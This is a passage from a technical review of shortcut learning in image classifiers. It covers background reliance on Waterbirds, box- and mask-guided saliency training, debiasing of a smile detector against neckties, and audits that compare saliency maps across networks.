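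Eisenberg and colleagues tested the faithfulness of the explanations on CUB, where the birds are in their original photographs and the task is to name the species. Keeping only the most important segment preserved the prediction in 90.5% of images, compared with 68.2% for a random segment. Deleting the five most important segments changed 22.2% of predictions, compared with 6.9% for random ones. So the ranking reflects what the model uses on CUB. They did not run this test on Waterbirds, where it could have shown whether the explanations reveal reliance on water or forest.

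### Guiding gradients with the origin of each pixel

When software edits a training image, it can record which pixels it changed. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this to get masks without human labelling. For Waterbirds, an image generator altered everything except the bird. The researchers compared each image before and after, treated the pixels that had changed a lot as background, and penalised the input gradient there:

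$$L_{PG} = \big\lVert (1-M)\odot\nabla_{x} f_y(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The mask *M* is 1 on the unchanged pixels and 0 on the edited ones, and *f_y* is the score of the correct class. The penalty resembles those Viviano and colleagues tested on X-rays, and it has the same limits as other penalties on input gradients. The penalty covers only the correct class, so it could also miss evidence that the network moves to the other class.

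Accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.2% with ordinary training, 71.4% with the edited images alone and 80.7% with the penalty added. Nagano and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from birds on mismatched backgrounds. Enlarging or shrinking the bird's area in the mask by 30% lowered accuracy by less than one point. That could mean the method tolerates poor masks, or that exactly where the penalty is applied matters little. On CUB, a random mask worked much worse than the real one, but the researchers didn't test this on Waterbirds.

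The researchers did not measure saliency maps on Waterbirds either. The paper shows selected pictures in which the heat moves towards the bird, but these come from the experiments on locating birds in CUB, which do not show where the heat fell in the Waterbirds classifier. In the CUB experiments, they also measured how well boxes derived from the maps matched hand-drawn boxes. With VGG-16, the older of two networks, the average score rose from 62.3% to 65.1%, but the score at the strictest threshold, an intersection over union of 0.7, fell from 28.6% to 23.1%. The maps located the bird more often but outlined it less exactly.

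### When the background is useful evidence

Real gulls spend more time near water than in bamboo forests, so the background can help identify them, although Waterbirds treats it as irrelevant by design. Suppose a half-hidden bird appears against water, and its visible parts favour "landbird" by 4 to 1. If water appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, the background favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1. Assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent within each class, the combined odds are 19 to 4, which gives an 83% probability that the bird is a waterbird. If the background had no link to the class, the probability would be only 20%.

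A classifier that ignores the background will predict "landbird" in both situations, which is the better answer after the link breaks but the worse one while it holds. Group DRO and refitting lower average accuracy, perhaps partly because they discard the information in the background. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where people will use the classifier. A bird survey at a single lake might benefit from the link, while an app for travellers might not.

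Kirichenko and colleagues saw this drawback on ImageNet-9, a set of ordinary photographs in nine broad classes. A network with its last layer fitted to the original photographs scored 92% on objects cut out against black, but 86% on objects with randomly swapped backgrounds. Refitting the layer on swapped images improved both scores. When the refitting data combined swapped and original images, accuracy on the original photographs fell only slightly, and the researchers attribute this to the loss of relevant information in the background.

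## Birds, dogs and cats: training with boxes around the object

Instead of changing the training photographs by swapping backgrounds, a developer can draw a box around the object in some of them and penalise the network when its saliency map highlights areas outside the box. Drawing a box takes much less work than tracing the object's outline, but the corners of the box usually contain some background.

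*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared many versions of this approach and found that it could raise accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used boxes to train networks on photographs of pets. These networks did much worse, and swapping the background changed about three quarters of their predictions.

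### The Energy loss

Rao and colleagues worked mainly with VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs that often show several kinds of object. They took networks that could already classify these photographs and trained them further on the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{class} + \lambda L_{loc} \qquad\qquad L_{loc} = -\frac{\sum_u M_u A_u^+}{\sum_u A_u^+}$$

Here *A⁺_u* is the heat at position *u* in the map for one class, with negative values set to zero. The mask *M* is 1 inside the boxes around that class and 0 outside, and λ sets the weight of the second loss, which Rao and colleagues call the Energy loss. The fraction is the share of heat inside the boxes, and the minus sign makes training increase it. When a photograph shows several classes, each training step uses the map for one of them, chosen at random.

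They compared the Energy loss with three older losses, including a version of Right for the Right Reasons. The strongest of these was the L1 loss, which compares the map with a filled box, position by position. It therefore rewards heat in the corners of the box even where they show only background, whereas the Energy loss doesn't depend on where in the box the heat falls.

A network can reduce the Energy loss without using the background any less, for instance by raising the object weight, as in the 2×2 grid.

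### Accuracy against localisation

Rao and colleagues trained each combination of network, saliency method and loss with three values of λ, and evaluated it at many points during training. They discarded a network if another was at least as good on F1, share of heat in the box and intersection over union, and better on at least one of them. The remaining networks form a curve that shows how much accuracy a developer gives up for each gain in localisation.

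The Energy loss gave the best curves for the share of heat in the box, and L1 usually gave the best curves for intersection over union. Each loss did best on the measure it most resembles, so these results do not show which maps are better.

Most curves showed a trade-off between heat share and F1, which Rao and colleagues attribute to the loss of context that still helps on these test photographs. A few networks improved on both. One variant of ResNet-50, designed so that integrated gradients take little compute, gained 7.2 percentage points in heat share and 1.4 points in F1.

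B-cos networks, which are designed to give each pixel's contribution to the class score directly, had the best results for detailed maps at the level of the input image. One B-cos network had 71.7% of its map's heat inside the boxes and an F1 of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for the best plain ResNet-50.

Training with boxes on only 25 VOC photographs, 1% of the training set, raised the heat share by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the photographs worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the boxes by as much as 50% made almost no difference to networks trained with the Energy loss, but made the results much worse for those trained with the L1 loss.

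Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, a reproducibility study named after the original, confirmed on COCO that the Energy loss tolerates oversized boxes. They also found a flaw in the measure behind it, the share of heat in the box, which rose with the size of the box (correlation 0.82). A map that spreads its heat evenly over the photograph scores 0.8 if the box covers 80% of the picture and 0.1 if it covers 10%, so a high score may only reflect a large object.

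Boxes also contain background, so heat inside a box may not be on the object. On 100 COCO photographs, Sauter and colleagues found that an average of 35% of the heat fell inside the boxes but only 16% fell on the objects.

### Waterbirds with a perfect link

To test their method against a shortcut, Rao and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training and validation images is on water and every landbird is on land. They used boxes for only 1% of the training images. The table shows accuracy on the two groups missing from training and on the whole test set.

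| Network and training | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, no boxes | 43.4% | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, Energy loss on input maps | 56.1% | 40.4% | 71.2% |
| Plain ResNet-50, no boxes | 53.7% | 39.6% | 70.8% |
| Plain ResNet-50, Energy loss on input maps | 47.9% | 42.4% | 71.2% |
| Plain ResNet-50, Energy loss on last-layer maps | 60.7% | 56.1% | 78.1% |

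Rao and colleagues highlight the B-cos networks, whose accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. They call this the worst group, but the networks did even worse on landbirds on water, so actual worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. The plain ResNet-50 with the loss on its last layer made a more convincing gain, from 39.6% to 56.1%.

The effect on waterbirds on land seems real. Sauter and colleagues had to rewrite the code for this test, and in a single run their B-cos network improved from 40.5% to 55.0% on that group.

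Even the best network in the table relied heavily on the background. It correctly classified 99.5% of landbirds on land but 56.1% on water, and 97.0% of waterbirds on water but 60.7% on land. A mismatched background lowered its accuracy by 40 percentage points, averaged over the two kinds of bird, compared with 52 before the box training. AutoBackSwap did far better when trained on a set without mismatched birds, although its developers marked more images and had more favourable tuning data.

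The paper shows guided maps that move from the background to the bird, and a few that stay on the wrong part of the picture. It gives no localisation scores for Waterbirds, so a reader can't compare the improvement in the maps with the gain in accuracy.

### A gate that learns the box

With the Energy loss, as with Debiased-CAM, researchers train the same map that they later score. Liang and colleagues tried to keep training and scoring separate with a method they call Box-Guided Evidence Routing. It works in four steps:

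1. A network such as ResNet-50 turns the photograph into its last grid of features. Each cell *u* holds a list of numbers, *H_u*.
2. A small added layer, the gate, gives each cell a value between 0 and 1.
3. The network multiplies each cell's features by its gate value, averages the results over the grid, and computes the class scores from the average.
4. Training penalises both wrong labels and differences between the gate and the hand-drawn box.

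In symbols, for a grid of *n* cells:

$$M_u = \sigma(v\cdot H_u + b) \qquad\qquad s_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u M_u\,(w_k\cdot H_u) + c_k$$

$$L = L_{class} + \lambda\, L_{BCE}(M, B)$$

*M* is now the gate, and the function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The gate has weights *v* and offset *b*, and class *k* has weights *w_k* and offset *c_k*. *B* is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. *L_BCE* is a cross-entropy, balanced within each image so that a large background doesn't outweigh a small box. Liang and colleagues set λ to 2 for the birds. After training, the network computes the gate from the photograph, without needing a box.

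They score a Grad-CAM map of the features before the gate. This map is not part of the loss, so it can differ from what the classifier uses. In the grid where the object contributes 2 points to the class score and the background 3, a gate of 0.9 on the object and 0.1 on the background reduces these contributions to 1.8 and 0.3, so 86% of the evidence comes from the object. If the network treats the gate as fixed when it computes the gradient, Grad-CAM still gives the object only 40% of the heat. The gate scales the whole map without changing its shape, so the map can improve only if training changes the features or the class weights.

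### Results on birds and dogs

Liang and colleagues first tested the method on identifying species in CUB photographs. To measure localisation, they drew a box around a hot region of each map and compared it with the hand-drawn box. They calculated the share of photographs in which the two boxes' intersection over union reached 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, choosing the best heat cut-off for each level. The average of the three shares is called the box score in the rest of this section.

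Ordinary training gave a box score of 0.584 and an accuracy of 74.9%. The gate raised the box score to 0.715 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 74.8%. When the researchers applied the same kind of loss directly to a class activation map, the box score reached 0.769, but accuracy fell by about 1.2 points. On Stanford Dogs, the gate raised the box score from 0.757 to 0.832 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

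At the single settings compared here, the gate seems to offer a better trade-off than training the map, but the comparison changes when λ varies. Each row below gives the results of one training run per method on CUB.

| λ | Gate: accuracy | Gate: box score | Map trained directly: accuracy | Map trained directly: box score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.6% | 0.654 | 74.9% | 0.671 |
| 0.5 | 74.1% | 0.670 | 74.8% | 0.710 |
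| 1 | 75.3% | 0.699 | 74.5% | 0.740 |
| 2 | 74.7% | 0.717 | 73.9% | 0.771 |

Training the map directly with a λ of 0.5 gave almost the same accuracy and box score as the gate with a λ of 2. A λ of 1 raised the box score to 0.740 and lowered accuracy by another 0.3 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs. Raising the gate's λ to 4 did not improve its box score further. A developer who wants the best-looking map would therefore do better to train it directly, and one who wants a moderate improvement could use either method.

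The gain in box score is also weak evidence about backgrounds, because ordinary training already put 79% of the heat inside the bird's box and the hottest point on target in 96.6% of photographs. The gate raised these figures to 84% and 99.5%. Much of the gain must therefore come from maps that match the extent of the bird better, rather than from heat that moved off the background.

A test without saliency maps led to a similar conclusion. Liang and colleagues added heavy noise or blur either inside or outside the box in 1,000 CUB photographs. When the background was damaged, accuracy was 71.1% for ordinary training and 72.0% for the gate, a difference well within the variation between runs. Accuracy fell to 4.8% and 2.1%, respectively, when the bird was damaged. Both networks depended mainly on the bird, so the gate had little reliance on the background to remove.

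### What produced the better maps

Several controls show which part of the method improved the maps on CUB.

| Version | Accuracy | Box score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 0.584 |
| Gate added to a frozen network | 73.1% | 0.597 |
| Gate trained on shuffled boxes | 73.4% | 0.619 |
| Gate trained but not used | 75.1% | 0.683 |
| Full method | 74.8% | 0.715 |

In the frozen version, the researchers kept the features from ordinary training and trained only the gate and the last layer. The maps barely improved, so most of the gain requires changing the features.

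In the shuffled version, each photograph got the box from another photograph, and about a quarter of the gain remained. The wrong boxes may have helped because birds tend to appear near the middle of a photograph, so another bird's box is often roughly right.

The most informative control trained the gate to match the box but let the classifier ignore the gate, and it kept 76% of the gain. Learning to find the bird evidently changes the features in ways that improve the saliency map, even when the classifier can use cells outside the bird.

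A related comparison, which used an earlier form of the loss, shows the reverse. Blacking out the background of the training photographs removes background cues directly, but it raised the box score only from 0.588 to 0.595. A developer who judged methods by this score would prefer the gate, whether or not it did more to prevent a shortcut.

### Why the gain on Swin-T failed its check

Swin-T, a vision transformer, improved the most, with its box score rising from 0.280 to 0.896. The saliency maps behind that score turned out to show the gate.

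The class score depends on the features in two ways, because the features carry the evidence and also determine the gate. For a network like ResNet-50, Liang and colleagues show that the Grad-CAM weights split accordingly:

$$\alpha_k = \mu\, w_k + \beta_k\, v$$

The numbers μ and β_k depend on the photograph. The *w_k* part produces the usual map of evidence for the class. The *v* part adds a multiple of *v · H_u*, which the gate uses to determine whether a cell belongs to the object. If this part is large, the map resembles the gate, which the researchers trained to match the box.

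To check for this, they recomputed each map while treating the gate as a constant, which removes the *v* part. The box score barely changed on ResNet-50, from 0.715 to 0.712, but on Swin-T it fell from 0.896 to 0.256, below the 0.280 of ordinary training. The original Swin-T maps had a correlation of 0.91 with the gate and −0.16 with the recomputed maps. The equation is exact only for the simpler networks, but the check works on any of the networks.

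Grad-CAM worked correctly on Swin-T, since changes in the features do affect the class score through the gate. But the high box score measured how well the gate had learned the boxes. Liang and colleagues had tried to avoid this circularity by keeping the map out of the loss.

ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, passed the check, but its box score fell from 0.291 to 0.253 with the gate. For DenseNet-121 on two collections of chest X-rays, 94% and 78% of the gain remained after the check.

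Which method does better on the X-rays also depends on the measure. On a pneumonia collection, the gate and the directly trained map had almost equal box scores, 0.427 and 0.420, but the gate's maps had only 38% of their heat inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 57% for the directly trained maps.

### Pets with a background shortcut

Liang and colleagues then built a dataset in which the background was a shortcut. They started from Oxford-IIIT Pet, a collection of cat and dog photos, and combined animals with backgrounds so that species correlated with background during training. They took the animals and backgrounds from separate sets of photos so that traces of the original animal could not reveal the correct label.

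The researchers trained one network with the gate and another with the loss applied directly to the map, then tested both. On images that showed only the animal, with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the networks were between 50% and 52% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept the animal and swapped the background, each network changed its answer for about 74% of the images.

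The test on the animal alone again has the weakness that its images are unfamiliar to the classifier. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies how classifiers use visual cues, avoids this problem by replacing Waterbirds backgrounds with real scenes of the opposite kind. The swap test on the pets is similar, so it provides stronger evidence than the test on the animal alone.

A network that ignores the animal can still have a flip rate of only 74%, because it sometimes misidentifies the background. Suppose it recognises the type of background 85% of the time. Swapping the background changes its answer when it gets both backgrounds right or both wrong. If the errors are independent, this happens in 0.85² + 0.15², or about 74%, of cases. The networks' accuracy on the animal alone was also close to guessing, and together these results are what one would expect if they barely used the animal.

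The maps are harder to judge. Liang and colleagues say the maps "concentrate strongly" on the target, but they report no scores for ordinary training on the altered photographs, so the nearest comparison is ordinary training on the original ones.

| Training | Test photographs | Share of heat on target | Box score | Answers changed by a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original pets | 0.677 | 0.739 | Not reported |
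| Gate | Altered pets | 0.348 | 0.235 | 74% |
| Map trained directly | Altered pets | 0.615 | 0.503 | 74% |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the target for the original pets was the animal's outline and the altered images may show the animals at a different size. Even so, almost two thirds of the heat in the gate network's maps lay outside the target, so a developer who looked at them would arguably have had reason to suspect that the network relied on the background.

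The directly trained map is a better counterexample. It had 61.5% of its heat on the target, not far below the share from ordinary training on the original photographs, yet the network's answers followed the background just as often. Comparing the two box-trained networks also avoids the problem of different test sets. One had nearly twice the other's share of heat on the animal, but they relied on the background equally.

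The experiment can't show whether the boxes helped, because the flip rate under ordinary training is unknown. It might also have been 74%, or it might have been 95%. The result establishes that a moderately well-placed map can coexist with a strong shortcut, but not that box training fails to weaken one.

### Background information inside the box

One possible explanation is that the cells inside the box already contain information about the background. Each cell in a late layer draws on a large area of the photograph, so the cell over a cat's head may also respond to the sofa behind it. A gate that closes every cell outside the box would then leave part of the shortcut in place, even though a map would show heat on the cat.

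Other studies support parts of this account. *Size Matters* (2021) trained VGG networks on small pictures and fitted a separate simple classifier to each cell of the feature grid. In the last layer, each cell alone separated the classes about as well as the average of all the cells, so information had spread across the grid. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) notes that background cells next to a hidden object encode the edge of the mask because their fields of view overlap it.

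In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) tested the idea most directly. They trained networks to name the species in CUB photographs and tested them on the same species against different backgrounds in Waterbirds. One version erased the background before the network processed the image. Another processed the whole image and then erased the late cells outside the bird, much as a gate would if it had learned the outline perfectly. The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds for ConvNeXt-B.

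| | No mask | Late cells erased | Image background erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last layer trained | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| All layers trained | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |

When all layers were trained, erasing the late cells gave only a fifth of the gain from erasing the background in the image. Much of the background's influence had apparently reached the cells covering the bird. Liang and colleagues' main method also trains all layers, so this row matches their experiment more closely.

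When Aniraj and colleagues kept the features fixed and trained only the last layer, however, erasing the late cells worked almost as well as erasing the background in the image. Perhaps training all the layers lets the network carry useful background information into the cells that survive the mask. The two rows also differ in training length and in how the researchers altered the images, so this is only one interpretation.

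In transformers, information can spread even further, because every part of the image can influence every other. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, used features from one part of a bird to predict attributes of another. With a recent transformer, features from the wing predicted attributes of the head almost as well as features from the head did. Dividing the image into parts before computing the features greatly reduced this mixing. These tests measured leaks between parts of the bird, not from the background, but either kind of leak would make a map misleading even if it highlighted the right cells.

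The pet networks had other ways to keep the shortcut. A gate value of 0.1 reduces a background cell's contribution tenfold, and a class weight ten times larger restores it. The map before the gate would then show more heat on the background, which fits the gate network's low scores. For the directly trained network, the penalty applied only to the correct class's map, so the network could have moved the background's evidence to the other class, as in the fish and dog example. Liang and colleagues did not test any of these explanations on the pets.

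### Why the Waterbirds result looks better

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rao and colleagues compared networks trained with and without boxes and found that boxes helped, but the networks trained with boxes still lost an average of 40 to 50 points of accuracy when the background didn't match the bird. Liang and colleagues found that networks still relied heavily on the shortcut after box training, but did not report how heavily they relied on it to begin with. In both cases, box training may weaken the shortcut but leave most of it in place.

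The networks may also have differed in how well they could classify the animal without its background. Kirichenko and colleagues' network, trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird, could still recognise the birds against plain grey. If Rao and colleagues' networks were similar, training them to rely slightly more on the bird could correct many errors. The pet networks did no better than chance when shown only the animal, so moving the heat in their saliency maps onto the animal may not have been enough.

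Background information leaking into the cells of late layers does not explain the difference between the studies very well. If this leakage were the main obstacle, Rao and colleagues should have had more success with maps at the input, where each position refers to actual pixels. But for the plain ResNet-50, the loss on the last layer worked much better on both mismatched groups. However, input maps of plain networks are noisy and hard to train, which could hide any advantage they have.

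Three additions to the pet experiment would help to separate these explanations. Running the swap test on a network with ordinary training would show whether the boxes reduced reliance at all. Training a small classifier to recognise the background from only the cells inside the animal's box would show whether the information had leaked there. Erasing the background before the network processes the image would show how much of the shortcut depended on it.

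## Neckties and smiles: maps before and after debiasing

The box experiments measured how much heat fell on a marked object. When a shortcut has a fixed place in the picture, researchers can instead mark the shortcut and measure how much heat it loses after debiasing. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) did this with neckties in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*. They selected photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so that smiling correlated with wearing a tie, and trained a network on them to detect smiles. They then applied five debiasing methods and compared the maps from before and after.

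The study treats the tie as a "protected attribute", a term from fairness research for a property that should not affect a decision. In CelebA, a tie is a strong sign that the person is a man, so a network that relies on ties may treat men and women differently.

The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for one epoch to classify smiles. They controlled the strength of the correlation between ties and smiles by leaving out photographs with some combinations of the two. They debiased the network on separate photographs with the same correlation and tested it on photographs where ties and smiles were unrelated. A second version of the experiment with hats led to the same conclusions.

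They measured bias with equalised odds, which compares error rates between people with and without ties. Suppose the network recognises 90% of smiles on people without ties and 70% on people with them, a gap of 20 points. Among people who aren't smiling, it wrongly detects a smile on 10% of those without ties and 5% of those with them, a gap of 5 points. The score is the larger gap, 20 points, and a lower score is better.

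### Moving the cut-off and fine-tuning for fairness

All five methods are part of DetoxAI, a software library that Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues introduced in 2025. The simplest, threshold optimisation, leaves the network unchanged and moves the cut-off score, usually 0.5, above which the classifier reports a smile. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) allows the cut-off to differ between groups. DetoxAI's documentation describes a simpler version, which searches between 0.05 and 0.95 for a single cut-off that narrows the equalised-odds gap. An extreme cut-off can narrow the gap unhelpfully, by giving nearly everyone the same label so that the two groups' error rates match.

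Two other methods use adversarial fine-tuning, in which a second network guides further training of the first. In the version from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the second network is trained to predict the protected attribute, here the tie. The classifier learns to make that prediction harder, as in the adversarial variant tested on X-rays.

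In *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) trained a second network to estimate how biased the classifier is. This estimate has a useful gradient, so the classifier can learn to reduce it, which isn't possible with a gap in error rates calculated by counting right and wrong labels. Savani and colleagues also found that networks trained from different random starts varied much more in bias than in accuracy, so a ranking of methods based on one starting network may not hold for another.

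### Removing a concept from the features

The last two methods belong to the Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) family, which Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They remove the effect of a concept, such as a tie, from the network's internal features. For each photograph, they need only a label for whether it contains the concept, not a mask.

The first step is to find the concept's direction. For each photograph, the neurons in a chosen layer produce a list of numbers, called activations. Anders and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it, and used the classifier's weights as the direction.

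Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, found that this direction can be far from the true one. For example, suppose one neuron responds to both ties and bright light, and another only to bright light. The best classifier subtracts the second neuron from the first to cancel the effect of the light. Its direction therefore includes the second neuron, although adding a tie to a photograph changes only the first. Dreyer and colleagues recommend measuring how each neuron varies with the concept label:

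$$h = \sum_x (a(x)-\bar a)(t(x)-\bar t)$$

Here *a(x)* is the list of activations for photograph *x*, *t(x)* is 1 if the photograph contains the concept and 0 if not, and the bars mark averages. The second neuron now gets a value near zero, provided the light is unrelated to ties. In tests where the researchers inserted the artifact and knew the true direction, the direction from this formula had a cosine similarity to it above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with below 0.6 for linear classifiers.

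The two methods then use the direction differently:

$$\text{A-ClArC:}\quad a'(x) = a(x)+\gamma(x)\,h \qquad\qquad \text{RR-ClArC:}\quad L_{RR} = \big(\nabla_a f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

A-ClArC adds the tie concept to the activations of every photograph during fine-tuning. It sets the amount γ so that each photograph has as much of the concept as the average photograph with a tie. The tie signal is then the same in every photograph, so it no longer helps to predict a smile.

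RR-ClArC penalizes the slope of the network's output *f* along the direction *h*, so that slightly more or less "tie" in the features should not change the prediction. It freezes all layers up to the chosen one, because training them would make the direction outdated. The network therefore still detects ties as well as before, as with the background in the 2×2 grid.

The penalty applies to features rather than pixels, so it can also deal with shortcuts that have no location. Dreyer and colleagues linked brightness to age in X-rays of children's hands. On brightened test images, RR-ClArC raised VGG-16's accuracy from 49.8% to 77.7%, while Right for the Right Reasons, which needs a mask, left it at 49.8%. In a CelebA test closer to the necktie study, shirt collars were correlated with hair that wasn't blond. RR-ClArC raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on photographs with collars from 58.3% to 75.3%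 but lowered it on the clean test set from 96.8% to 95.8%. The researchers expect some loss of clean accuracy when the concept's direction overlaps with useful features.

### Four measures of heat on the tie

Sztukiewicz and colleagues drew a rectangle around the area where a tie usually appears and proposed four measures:

- The relevance fraction is the share of heat inside the rectangle. Because the rectangle marks the shortcut and not the object, a lower share is better.
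- The average difference is the mean drop in heat per pixel inside the rectangle, from the ordinary network's map to the debiased one.
- The decreased fraction is the share of pixels in the rectangle whose heat went down.
- The significance test computes the average drop for each photograph and tests whether the mean of these drops is above zero. It returns 1 if the p-value is below 0.01 and 0 otherwise.

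Suppose the rectangle has four pixels. The table compares two possible maps after debiasing.

| | Heat on the tie pixels | Heat elsewhere | Relevance fraction | Average difference | Decreased fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 25% | | |
| After, heat moved | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 45 | 10% | 1.25 | 75% |
| After, whole map halved | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 15 | 25% | 1.25 | 100% |

The map in the last row is only fainter, and the tie has the same share of the heat as before. Its average difference is the same as for the map where heat moved, and its decreased fraction is better. Only the relevance fraction distinguishes the two maps.

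A different weakness of the significance test is that even a tiny average drop becomes significant with enough photographs. If the drops average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, the p-value is about 0.16 for 100 photographs but below 0.001 for 1,000.

Negative values cause another problem. The main maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives negative scores to pixels that count against a class, and the formulas do not take absolute values. If debiasing changes a tie pixel from −3 to 0, the network has stopped using the tie, but the average difference records this as an increase in heat.

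This could matter here because in the ordinary network's maps for smiling people with ties, the tie counted strongly against a smile. That is surprising if ties went with smiling in the training data, and the paper does not explain it. Stefanowski, a member of the team, also writes in the later *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) that the networks misclassified people with ties as not smiling.

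### Where the pictures and the numbers disagree

The researchers compared the methods by eye, using maps averaged over 128 photographs, and with the four measures.

| Method | Averaged maps | Map measures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold optimisation | Little or no change | No change | Fell as the correlation grew |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Modest reduction on the tie | Good on most measures, especially for the 2018 method | Rose with the correlation for the 2018 method |
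| A-ClArC | Clear reduction on the tie | Large drops, usually a lower relevance fraction | Fell |
| RR-ClArC | Almost no heat left on the tie, except in one of four groups | Large drops, usually a lower relevance fraction | Fell |

Threshold optimisation couldn't have changed the maps, because it doesn't change the network. The result is still useful as a control. A developer can make error rates more equal without changing how the network's score depends on the tie.

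In the averaged maps, both versions of adversarial fine-tuning "largely preserve the overall saliency patterns" of the ordinary network. But Sztukiewicz and colleagues also write that the 2018 method scored "remarkably well" on the map measures, and they conclude that fine-tuning can significantly shift the network's reasoning. The worked example suggests one explanation for the difference, since a map that became slightly fainter everywhere would keep its pattern but score well on two of the measures. Small drops across many photographs could also pass the significance test without being visible. Averaging can hide changes too, because positive and negative values cancel.

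The methods rank differently again when judged by behaviour. The 2018 method had the best equalised-odds score, which it optimises directly, but the ClArC methods changed the averaged maps more, so a developer choosing by the maps would not have picked the method with the smallest gap in error rates.

Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that methods which move heat off the tie tend to be fairer, and vice versa. The ClArC results support the first claim, because these methods reduced the equalised-odds gap without training on any fairness measure. The converse can't hold for every method, since threshold optimisation is designed to reduce the gap but never changes the map. Stefanowski makes the stronger claim that most of the methods eliminated the network's undesirable focus. That fits the averaged maps for the ClArC methods better than those for adversarial fine-tuning.

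The fall in accuracy with the ClArC methods is worrying because the test photographs had no link between ties and smiles, so a network that stopped using the tie should have become more accurate on them. The methods probably also removed useful information.

One possible reason is that ties and smiles were correlated in the debiasing photographs, as they were in the training photographs. Suppose 80% of people with ties smile, compared with 20% of people without. A neuron that detects smiles then also varies with the tie label, and if it responds as strongly to smiles as another neuron does to ties, the "tie" direction contains 0.6 parts smile for every part tie. RR-ClArC's penalty would be zero for a network that ignored both neurons, but that network could not detect smiles. The penalty would also be zero for a network that gave the smile neuron a weight of 1 and the tie neuron a weight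 of −0.6, so that a tie lowered the smile score. Finding the direction from photographs where ties and smiles are unrelated would avoid this problem.

### Where the heat went

The four measures don't show whether heat moved from the tie to the mouth. In the worked example, heat outside the rectangle rose from 30 to 45, but the measures would be the same whether the extra heat fell on the lips, the hair or the wall. Sztukiewicz and colleagues say that the heat moved to facial features relevant to smiling, but they base this on the averaged maps. A second rectangle around the mouth would have let them measure the heat there.

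Ties tend to appear with other visible features, such as short hair or a jacket. A network that stopped using the tie could use those features to recognise the same group, and the heat would still disappear from the rectangle. Equalised odds would detect some of this because it measures behaviour, but it can't identify the cause. A gap between people with and without ties could come from the tie or from anything else that differs between the groups. To measure reliance on the tie itself, a researcher would have to paint ties out of some photographs and into others, as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches.

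### Comparing the maps of three networks

A rectangle also requires someone to know where the shortcut is. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, proposed an audit called OSCAR that needs only labels for a suspected attribute, such as gender. It compares the maps of three networks:

- The audited network predicts the label, such as blond hair, and may have learned a shortcut.
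- The balanced network predicts the same label but trains on data where the label and attribute are roughly unrelated.
- The attribute network predicts the attribute itself.

If the audited network uses gender to predict hair colour, its maps should resemble the gender network's maps in ways that the balanced network's maps do not. Comparing only the audited and gender networks' maps isn't enough, because all three networks may highlight the face for ordinary reasons.

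*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, an August 2026 follow-up from much of the same team, applies this idea to each image separately. It divides every map into a grid and ranks the cells by their average heat, which gives three lists of ranks: *u* for the audited network, *v* for the attribute network and *w* for the balanced one. It then computes two correlations:

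$$\rho_{shortcut} = \mathrm{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}) \qquad\qquad \rho_{task} = \mathrm{corr}(r_{u|v},\, r_{w|v})$$

The residual *r_{u|w}* is the part of *u* that a linear fit on *w* leaves unexplained, and the other residuals are defined the same way. The shortcut correlation is high when the audited and attribute networks agree beyond what the balanced network explains. The task correlation is the same measure with the attribute and balanced networks swapped. Multiplying the two standardised residuals in each cell gives that cell's contribution to the correlation, and the positive products form a shortcut map and a task map. The method then sorts the images' maps into recurring patterns, usually eight.

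For hair colour, the task maps concentrated on the hair and the shortcut maps on the lower part of the picture, which mostly shows clothing or background. For fluid around the lungs, the task maps highlighted the lungs, while the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow and areas below the lungs.

### Does the comparison find shortcuts?

Achara and colleagues tested whether the shortcut correlation tracks the strength of the shortcut. When 50 of 10,000 training images went against the shortcut, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.96 for hair colour and 0.91 for chest X-rays. As they raised the share of such images to 40%, worst-group accuracy rose and the correlation fell, towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for hair colour.

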